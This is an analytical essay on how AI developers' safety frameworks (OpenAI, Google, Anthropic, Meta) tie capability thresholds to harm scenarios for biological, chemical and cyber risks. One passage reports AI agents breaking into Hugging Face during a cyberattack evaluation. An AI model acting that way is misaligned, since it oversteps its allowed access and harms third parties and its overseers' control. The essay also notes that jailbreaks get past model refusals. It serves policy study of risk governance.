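# How AI safety frameworks describe the harm behind each risk threshold

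## What a harm scenario is and why safety frameworks have them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, test and manage severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones that year. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from companies as varied as Google DeepMind, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Naver. Five of the largest developers have since published new or fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that these versions still sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

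Safety frameworks concentrate on a few dangers and leave most of what can go wrong with AI to a company's ordinary policies. The main dangers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or carry out AI research with little human direction. Some frameworks also cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes what such risks have in common in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): the model adds something that existing tools do not, the harm would be severe and widespread, a credible though not necessarily likely path leads to it, and it could come suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

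The central part of a framework is a conditional promise, called an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy CBRN weapons, then the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer presumes that the model poses severe risk without added safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting who has access, and protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

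Where a framework gives a reason for setting a threshold at a particular ability and level, that reason is a harm scenario, a description of how a model could lead to a specific severe harm. Meta calls it a "threat scenario" and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls it a "systemic risk scenario". Developers arrive at scenarios through threat modelling, which means working out who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. They consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies set out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, and revise the threat model regularly as attackers find new uses for AI.

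### Capability, scenario, outcome, tolerance

Much writing on dangerous AI runs several claims together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an introductory brief, has this example: a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens may pose an unacceptable risk to society. The sentence begins with an ability and ends with a verdict. Who would follow the instructions, with what equipment, how many people would die and why society should not accept that risk are all left for the reader to fill in. With invented details, the full version has four parts:

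1. Capability: the model can coach a person with no training in biology through the production of a dangerous pathogen, and can work out what went wrong when a step fails.
2. Scenario: a small group that wants to kill many people, and has no expert among its members, gains access to the model, obtains the materials, completes the work with the model's advice and releases the pathogen before anyone notices.
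3. Outcome: thousands of people die.
4. Tolerance: the developer judges the risk of this intolerable, because nobody can reverse the deaths and because hardly any such group could have managed it alone.

The capability, scenario, outcome and tolerance have to be assessed in different ways. A developer can test the capability on the model itself. The scenario is a claim about the world outside the model, and microbiologists, police forces and historians of terrorism are the people who can judge it. It can be false even if the capability is real, for instance if the group in the scenario could never get the materials. Epidemiologists or economists can estimate the size of the outcome. The tolerance is a judgement about which risks are worth running for which benefits, so no experiment will settle it. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that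 the final decision on acceptable trade-offs needs public debate.

Two people who disagree about a threshold may therefore be disagreeing about any of the four, and a framework that merges them makes it hard to tell which. A framework can also state two of them without connecting them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the documents against a fixed list of criteria, gives OpenAI partial credit for defining "severe harm" in terms of deaths and dollars. It withholds full credit partly because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Outsiders therefore know which capabilities worry the company and how large a harm it has in mind, but not whether a model at the threshold would be expected to cause that much harm.

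### Why a capability is not yet a harm

These abilities are mostly useful. Knowledge of biology that speeds up drug discovery may also make it easier to build a weapon, and a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Whether harm follows depends on things that no test of the model measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that malicious actors may have no access to the model and that society may strengthen its defences in time. On this argument, a developer that ignores the likelihood of harm will set its thresholds too strictly and hold back models that would have done no damage.

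The Frontier Model Forum warns that capability thresholds used alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

Frameworks measure what a model adds against a baseline, the tools and knowledge that an actor is assumed to have without it, because detailed instructions are of little use to an attacker who could have found them in a library. Uplift is how much the model improves the actor's chance of success, speed or cost compared with that baseline, and marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what is already possible. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates uplift with a thought experiment in which determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise try to produce and release a particular weapon. All of them have basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and some also have the model. The test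 is whether those with the model succeed reasonably often, and more often than those without it. Nobody could run this experiment as described, since it would involve making and releasing the weapon, but it specifies what would have to be true for the capability to matter, which a biology exam score does not.

Developers write thresholds in terms of capability mainly because they can measure it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk. It adds that a complete model of every possible scenario is extremely difficult to build, so developers do better to begin with a limited number. Capability is a good proxy only if there is good reason to think that it tracks risk. The harm scenario provides that reason, and without one a capability threshold only marks a level of performance on a test.

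### What companies promised in Seoul

The demand that developers give such reasons comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary undertakings. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later, by METR's count. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

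The second of the eight commitments asks companies to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The text is reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents. Companies should assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should also take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and keep the thresholds in line with international agreements those governments have joined. Along with the thresholds, they should publish an explanation of how they decided on them and "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk".

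That last request is close to a request for harm scenarios, though it does not use the term. A company could meet its literal wording with little detail. Writing that a terrorist might use its model to build a weapon would count as an example of a situation, even with no account of the steps in between.

The word "deemed" doesn't specify who decides, but in practice the developer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the close of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". The two candidates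 they named were meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight.

Companies were slow to supply the explanations. Seven months after Seoul, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the thresholds published up to the middle of 2024 came with no account of the method behind them. Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments, did not mean this as a criticism. He thought that a company that waited until it had researched every threshold thoroughly might wait for years while its models kept improving, so a rough framework now was better than a rigorous one too late. That is a fair defence of a first framework, but it gets weaker with each revision. In late 2025, METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed six signatories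 that had not produced one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### Two kinds of threshold

The Seoul text uses the word "threshold" in two ways, which creates a difficulty for anyone writing a framework. In the second commitment, a threshold is the point at which a risk would be intolerable if nobody did anything about it. In the fourth, companies promise to continue developing or deploying a model only if residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, stays below the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy it at all if safeguards cannot achieve that. Both uses make sense if the threshold is a level of risk. But the commitments also allow companies to define thresholds by capability, and most do. A filter that blocks dangerous requests doesn't change the model's underlying ability, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold generally stays above it however good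 the filter is. The company therefore needs some other measure to decide whether it may release the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report distinguishes two kinds of threshold. *Enabling capability thresholds* identify abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. An enabling capability is one the model would need to contribute to a given scenario. The report's example, taken from Meta, is PhD-level proficiency in biology in a scenario about biological weapons. *Acceptable development or deployment thresholds* are the criteria for deciding whether a model that has crossed an enabling capability threshold is safe to train further or release once its safeguards are in place. That decision depends on how capable the model is, how well the safeguards are likely to work and how resilient society is to the harm.

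Crossing an enabling capability threshold does not in itself forbid release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the same post, OpenAI described the stronger safeguards it would use when releasing the model.

The harm scenario belongs to the enabling threshold, so developers first write it as if no safeguards existed. Karnofsky states that a threshold needs a plausible threat model in which an AI with the capability, widely deployed without the safeguards under discussion, would add to the risks that society already faces. Assuming the safeguards at this stage would be circular, because developers use the scenario to establish which safeguards the model needs. A developer that counted its refusal training from the outset could conclude that the model posed no severe risk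 and therefore needed no refusal training.

Describing a scenario without safeguards also has a practical use, because safeguards can fail and the scenario shows what is at stake if they do. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment notes that users could "jailbreak" the models of 2024, using certain patterns of dialogue to get past their refusals, and that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training altogether. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks likewise first evaluate what the model can do before mitigation, then analyze the residual risk.

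"No safeguards" here means only that the developer's measures are absent, and the rest of the world can still respond. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. It might cause some early losses, but banks would then spend more on detection, perhaps with the help of the same kind of AI, and the losses might never become catastrophic. Such a model could therefore fall short of his standard for a threshold even with no safeguards of its own, because a scenario has to remain very damaging after other people have reacted.

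Developers and researchers link thresholds to harms in three main ways. The most common is to start from a capability, such as expert-level help with weapons, and name the harm it could lead to. Meta's framework starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back to what a model would have to contribute for someone to bring it about. Others propose setting a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size and estimating whether the model would exceed it, much as aviation regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

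## Starting from a capability and naming the harm it could lead to

Most safety frameworks define each threshold as an ability, which the developer chose because of the harm it could lead to. In a 2024 sketch, Karnofsky called such abilities tripwires and asked for a plausible threat model behind each one. The frameworks now in force mostly follow that pattern, but they differ considerably in how much of the threat model they describe.

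Eight companies start from a capability when they set thresholds: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the coding-model start-up Magic and the Emirati technology company G42. METR counts nine companies with capability thresholds because it includes Meta, but Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would enable a particular scenario. The threats the eight companies name most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Magic and xAI rely more than most on scores in standard tests.

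Lawmakers and regulators also start from capabilities. In the passages that METR reproduces, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU Code of Practice asks its signatories for risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". Signatories may add estimates of risk, but the tiers must include capabilities.

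### Which abilities make the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks the ability behind it:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
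- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

Measurability differs from most of these conditions because it concerns what the company can test rather than the world outside the model, so it affects the list in a way that has little to do with danger. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked abilities to a list for further research. It cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which affect how likely the harm is. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which affects only whether OpenAI can assess that likelihood.

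OpenAI also dropped persuasion because it judged that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Google kept a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. The two abilities are much the same, but the companies disagree about the harm they could lead to.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a company gets from a harm to an ability. Google first looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then defines each "critical capability level", its name for a threshold, as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so. Suppose every path Google can foresee to a home-made pathogen requires advice on failed laboratory work. A model could then open one of those paths only if it could give that advice, but the attacker would still face other obstacles.

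On this account, a capability threshold marks a necessary condition for the harm. Falling short of the threshold is therefore good evidence that a model is safe, but reaching it is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. This also means that the developer thinks about the harm first, even when the framework names the capability first.

### Three developers' thresholds compared

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and Google's come from version 3.1, published in April 2026. For Anthropic, the table below uses the wording of version 2.2 of its policy, from 2025, which METR quotes. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The policy now labels its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, with CB-2 covering novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold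 for novel biological and chemical weapons among the latest changes.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm stated or implied | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | Gives people with a basic technical background enough help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Terror attacks by non-state actors become more likely and more frequent | How many more attacks, and how deadly |
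| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025 wording) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | An attack, implied by "deploy" | Which weapon, how many victims, how likely |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | What happens in the scenarios |
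| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws | Existing attacks multiply and may upset the balance between attackers and defenders | Who the victims are, and how the damage becomes severe |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives sufficient uplift with high-impact cyberattacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Who attacks, what they attack, how much uplift is sufficient |

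Anthropic has no cyber entry here because in 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability it would investigate, without setting a formal threshold.

The three biological thresholds cover different stages leading to a disaster. OpenAI's covers only the creation of the weapon by a novice, Anthropic's also includes the weapon's use, and Google's extends to expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Testing a model is not enough to establish that it has crossed Google's threshold, because someone also has to judge how many groups would try, how many would succeed and how many people would die. OpenAI's threshold is easier to test, but it leaves a longer gap between the test and the harm.

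The capability OpenAI describes would lead to the harm it names only if a person with basic training wanted to attack, obtained the materials, avoided detection and released the weapon effectively. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea and the acquisition of materials to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. They measure whether the model provides useful help at each stage, but good scores on each don't show that a real group could get through all the stages in order.

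The potential harm also depends on which actor a threshold describes. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, which millions of people hold. G42's wording, as quoted by METR, describes an individual with only introductory biology experience, which includes even more people. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams, which are few but far better equipped to turn advice into a weapon. A threshold written for novices therefore relies on a claim about how many people would try, while one written for states relies on a claim about how much a capable programme still lacks. None of the thresholds includes a figure for either.

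OpenAI describes the outcome much more fully for its higher biological threshold, "Critical". It says that spreading the ability to create a novel agent as severe as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available to society. A model can reach Critical either by enabling an expert to develop such an agent or by carrying out the full engineering or synthesis of "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. The stated harm concerns novel agents, so it does not obviously cover a model that produces an already regulated one from start to finish. That might well be catastrophic too, and OpenAI could have briefly addressed it.

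### Cyberattacks and the response of defenders

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes the harm as a change in conditions in which criminals can run more attacks, because a model can automate them, and defenders may fall behind. The entry doesn't explain how this would lead to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although OpenAI's own criteria require a plausible threat model with a harm of that size. The missing steps could include simultaneous attacks on hospitals or a long failure of payment systems, but different steps would call for different safeguards, and a reader cannot tell which steps OpenAI has in mind.

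OpenAI describes the ability more clearly at the Critical level. When it placed its model Astra there in September 2026, it explained that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out, without human direction, how to use them against a wide range of well-defended targets. The 2025 framework describes the possible result as a catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors", who might hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's stated reason for special concern is that novel methods of attack are unpredictable and scarce. The description includes targets and a mechanism, but still not who the attackers are or what would happen after an industrial system failed.

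Google explains more of its reasoning when it recommends how well to protect model weights, which depends on who would gain from a stolen model and whether they could steal it. Google thinks a leak could be highly damaging in the CBRN domain because defences against some of these threats are hard to build, but the actors with the most to gain have modest resources and are unlikely to be skilled thieves. For cyberattacks, it argues that well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage, so much stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. Google recommends the same security level in both cases, meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

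OpenAI worries that automating cyberattacks will favour attackers, while Google expects defenders to use automation as well. The two companies could run the same tests on the same model and still disagree about the harm. Evidence on how quickly organisations repair software flaws would help resolve that disagreement more than another model evaluation would.

OpenAI has also attached nearly the same abilities to much smaller harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has numbered tiers whose upper two levels for biological and cyber risks closely follow the older document's High and Critical levels. But its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the older document requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also replaced the column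 of associated harms with examples of what a model at each tier can do, which helps testers. In biology, for instance, a model at the middle tier gives help similar to talking with a specialist and good enough for successful troubleshooting. These descriptions of abilities don't establish the size of the harm, though, since nearly the same ability is paired with 50 deaths in one document and thousands of casualties in the other.

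OpenAI's 2025 thresholds may soon change. The company wrote that year that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra was close to that level, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach. OpenAI does not appear to have published new thresholds by November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

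### The case for testing abilities

The best argument for starting from a capability is that a developer can test for it before anyone is harmed, whereas evidence of the harm itself would come only after the first disaster. Most of these harms have never happened. OpenAI observes that developers can learn a good deal about existing risks from experience with released models, but that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms nobody has yet seen.

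Early tests have given some warning. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment that versions of its research tool deep research, tested before the company added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI could reach that conclusion and begin work on stronger safeguards without waiting for an attack. Google also plans for early warning by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it can look more closely at a model that reaches one before a later version crosses the critical level unnoticed.

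A model's failure on a capability test can be more informative than a pass. Google accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to a severe scenario. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI also says that, until 2025, its confidence that its models were safe to release came from their limitations.

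That confidence depends on the tests drawing out everything the model can do. Users keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. A model that fell just short of a threshold in the spring might cross it in the autumn with better software around it, even without retraining.

### When the ability arrives and the harm does not

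A model can cross a capability threshold without making the harm likely. Developers say that crossing it starts a second assessment and does not automatically ban the model. In that assessment, Google and OpenAI both consider how likely the harm that the capability could lead to is. Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, whether other public models offer the same ability with weaker protection, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse. If attempts are rare, the safeguards can be lighter. OpenAI lists the plausible ways the harm could come about in the planned release, matches safeguards to each, and decides how effective each safeguard has to be.

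The reply works well for OpenAI's High thresholds and Google's levels, but less well for OpenAI's Critical thresholds. At Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, however unlikely an attack may be. One can defend this where the outcome is millions of deaths, but the defence then depends on the severity of the outcome, and the thresholds mostly leave out the evidence for that severity.

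The language for the second assessment is also vaguer. OpenAI releases a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google once it judges the remaining risk acceptable, which it concedes will often involve some subjective analysis. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published the same month as the framework, welcomes its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together but objects that the passages on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. That criticism is fair, because a framework can precisely define the capability that triggers an assessment and still be vague about the harm that should decide the outcome.

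### When the harm comes by another route

A model may also do damage without crossing any threshold, or in a way the threshold's scenario did not include. Developers have mostly responded by adding to their lists of capabilities. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added "tracked capability levels" for risks that could arise at lower levels of ability. The one for CBRN weapons covers attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, and the review is proportionately lighter. OpenAI keeps a list of "research categories" for abilities that do not yet meet its five conditions, including carrying out a long series of actions without human direction and undermining safeguards.

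Longer lists help with dangers that someone has already thought of, but an incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. METR reported the following month that agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their skill at cyberattacks. Cyberattacks had been on OpenAI's list from the start, but the High threshold mainly describes malicious people using the model to attack others. In this case, the agents did the damage themselves, before any customer was involved.

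OpenAI had foreseen part of this. The entry for its High cyber threshold adds that a model that could also act on its own for long periods might get past the company's technical restrictions. It requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, but a test run does not clearly count as internal use. OpenAI wrote in its August post that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and by November it considered it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

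The threshold was based on the right capability, but some of the safeguards were in the wrong place. This is a likely failure for this approach because developers use the capability to decide when to act, but they rely on the harm scenario to decide where to put safeguards. A company that expects an outside attacker will focus on refusals and monitoring customers. One that expects the model itself to cause harm will start with the machines it uses to train and test the model.

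Capability thresholds can still have an advantage over detailed scenarios, because many routes to harm depend on the same few abilities. Skill at finding software flaws would help a criminal gang, a hostile state or a model that escapes its test environment, so a threshold on that skill can warn the developer even if it had considered only the gang. A threshold tied to one specific attack might not be triggered. How much protection the warning provides depends on whether the developer then considers the other routes or prepares only for the one it had in mind.

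## Starting from the harm and working back to the model

Google and OpenAI start from a harm and then define the threshold as an ability, while Meta writes the harm into the threshold itself. A model reaches one of Meta's upper levels when it could help bring about a particular threat scenario, whatever mix of skills it uses. The Frontier Model Forum calls such thresholds outcome-based and sees them as a possible link between capability thresholds and explicit limits on risk. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that a developer can also grade them by how useful the model would be to someone attempting the scenario.

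Meta (2025) first set out the approach in its *Frontier AI Framework* (version 1.1). Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, for the first time, loss of control.

### From an outcome to a risk level

Version 2 has six steps:

1. Choose the catastrophic outcomes to prevent.
2. Look for causal pathways to each one, in workshops with Meta's own specialists and, where appropriate, outside experts.
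3. Describe the pathways as threat scenarios, that is, real-world events that may be enough to produce the outcome, including who is involved and how they have access to the model.
4. List the enabling capabilities a model would need, along with any relevant tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive.
5. Design assessments of how far a model could contribute to each scenario. The first tests are easy ones meant to show that a risk is absent, and a model that does well on them goes on to more realistic tests.
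6. Assign a level of moderate or lower, high, or critical. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, do this on the basis of the model's performance before safeguards.

Meta lists an outcome only if it meets four criteria, each of which resembles one of the five conditions that OpenAI published two months after the first version of Meta's framework. The outcome must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one scenario on that pathway that Meta can simulate. It must be *catastrophic*, with effects that are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It must also be *net new* and *instantaneous or irremediable*. These terms mean much the same as in OpenAI's list, except that Meta judges whether an outcome is net new by comparing it with what existing tools other than general-purpose AI allow.

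Unlike OpenAI, Meta has no separate criterion that a risk be measurable, but asking for scenarios it can simulate has much the same effect. A pathway that experts find convincing but nobody knows how to test can therefore stay off the list. Version 2 sets such cases aside for possible inclusion later. They include drone swarms that a model directs to injure people, which have a sample outcome and scenario but are set aside because Meta considers the available tests too immature. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also set aside, partly because Meta, like OpenAI, sees access to materials as the main obstacle to a nuclear attack.

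The criteria also exclude harms that build up gradually or that people can partly repair. Meta accepts that these can be serious and leaves them to its other safety processes.

### A cyberattack and a chemical or biological weapon

The first cyber outcome in Meta's tables is that AI substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the scenario attached to it, a model contributes to a break-in at an organisation whose security is typical for its kind. The attackers might want a ransom or the company's most valuable trade secrets, and they get there through a chain of techniques, for much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. Meta gives four examples of enabling capabilities:

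- running a whole intrusion into a well-defended corporate network without setting off alarms
- writing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale
- creating malicious software that reliably evades common detection tools
- mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could

The assessment begins with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If a model scores below 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does no further testing. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model high and runs harder tests. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model completed an attack on a realistic corporate network of several machines within ten attempts and without triggering the standard defences.

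The first chemical and biological outcome is the proliferation of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one of its two scenarios, small cells of such people gain enough scientific capability to succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows. The model capabilities that would enable this include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts. When Meta applied version 2 to its language model Muse Spark, it tested general scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, then the bottlenecks that hold real attackers back. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* groups those bottlenecks into chemical threats, biological threats and the execution of an attack.

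Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios, so outsiders cannot check how one entry leads to the next. The general descriptions still show that the two rows end at different points. The cyber row ends with casualties or financial loss. In the chemical and biological row, the "outcome" is that more people are able to obtain a weapon, and the scenario ends once a group can do the laboratory work. Although Meta's approach is to begin with the harm, this row begins far from it and leaves out much the same later steps as OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

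In the cyber row, Meta does not say how large a "significant financial loss" must be, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm in dollars. One company's ransom payment might count as significant but would hardly meet Meta's own criterion of devastating effects.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The largest change between the versions concerns how much a model has to matter to a scenario.

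| Level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. "Develop with mitigations" |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. "Deploy with mitigations" |
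| Moderate (version 2: "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. "Release" | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to a scenario. "Deploy" |

In 2025, Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. It would rate a model critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This test is very hard to meet. If two companies each had a model that could coach a novice through the same difficult stage of making a weapon, then on a literal reading neither model would be critical, because the novice could use either one.

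Meta's reasoning for the strict wording has a gap. The first version of its framework described a scenario as an essential part of the path to an outcome. Meta concluded that if a model did not uniquely enable that part, the part was "still a barrier" and nobody could use the model to reach the outcome. This follows if the model isn't capable enough to enable that part, but not if the model is fully capable and something else would do the job equally well, because then the barrier has already gone.

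Under Meta's new standard, a model only has to be "a material factor" in the outcome to "substantially contribute" to it. Both models in the example could qualify. The standard therefore covers models at a lower level of ability, as well as models with equally capable competitors.

How far Meta has lowered the threshold depends on the risk level. In its change log, Meta describes "substantially contribute" as replacing "uniquely enable" for both high and critical, but high had previously depended on "significant uplift", which is not very different from a substantial contribution. The change to high is more about the burden of proof. A model used to be rated high if it *provided* significant uplift, and now it is rated high if it *could* contribute substantially. Doubt therefore counts towards the higher rating, and in April 2026 Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risks,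 before safeguards, because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to one or more scenarios.

The drop is larger at the critical level. A model can now be critical because of what might happen during development, even if it isn't indispensable to anyone.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced version 2 as "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a reasonable description of the tests a model has to pass, but the consequences of failing them sound milder because the labels "stop development" and "do not release" are gone. The practical difference is smaller than the change in labels suggests. Under the first version, staff also had to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk, and a lasting halt was required only if they could not find adequate safeguards.

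Version 2 also removes from its table of risk levels a procedure that could have weakened the old critical level. Under version 1.1, if a model appeared to enable a scenario, Meta would pause and look for other obstacles on the way to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again, and the rating could fall to high. This made some sense when each scenario covered only part of a pathway, but it also meant that Meta could add requirements for the critical level after a model appeared to meet the existing ones. The scenarios in version 2 are supposed to cover the whole pathway.

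### Whether outcomes outlast capabilities

Meta's main argument for starting from outcomes is that they change less than capabilities do. In ten years, people will still want to prevent mass poisoning, but a list of worrying capabilities may be out of date within a year. Meta added in 2025 that the approach avoids "over-ascribing risk" to a capability that also has good uses. It also argued that the approach would let it focus on the most urgent dangers rather than theoretical ones.

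Meta's record over 14 months partly supports its argument that outcomes are more stable than capabilities. Its revision barely changed the three chemical and biological outcomes, mainly adding chemical weapons to the second. But Meta rewrote all three cyber outcomes. The first had been the automated compromise of a corporate network protected by best practices, with no mention of what anybody would lose. That describes a capability, and it became outdated as capabilities do. Outcomes do seem to last longer, but Meta had listed few real ones for cybersecurity.

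The enabling capabilities are better evidence for its case. In 2025, the only example listed for that first cyber scenario was completing complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. By July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 had solved 92.9% of a public set of 40 professional-level challenges on the first attempt, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Yet it finished only one of ten simulated attacks across several machines, and did so once in 20 attempts. Under a threshold based on capture-the-flag scores, the model would have counted as a professional intruder, though it could rarely complete a whole intrusion. Meta now uses those scores only to decide whether a model needs harder tests.

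### Were the cyber outcomes set too high?

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the week the first version appeared, objected that the threshold for the cyber outcomes seemed very high. The post does not elaborate, but the wording of version 1.1 supports the objection. In the first scenario, the model had to completely automate an operation against a target that was fully patched and protected by state-of-the-art security. In the second, the model had to find unknown flaws in software that used every recommended protection, and exploit them before defenders could repair them.

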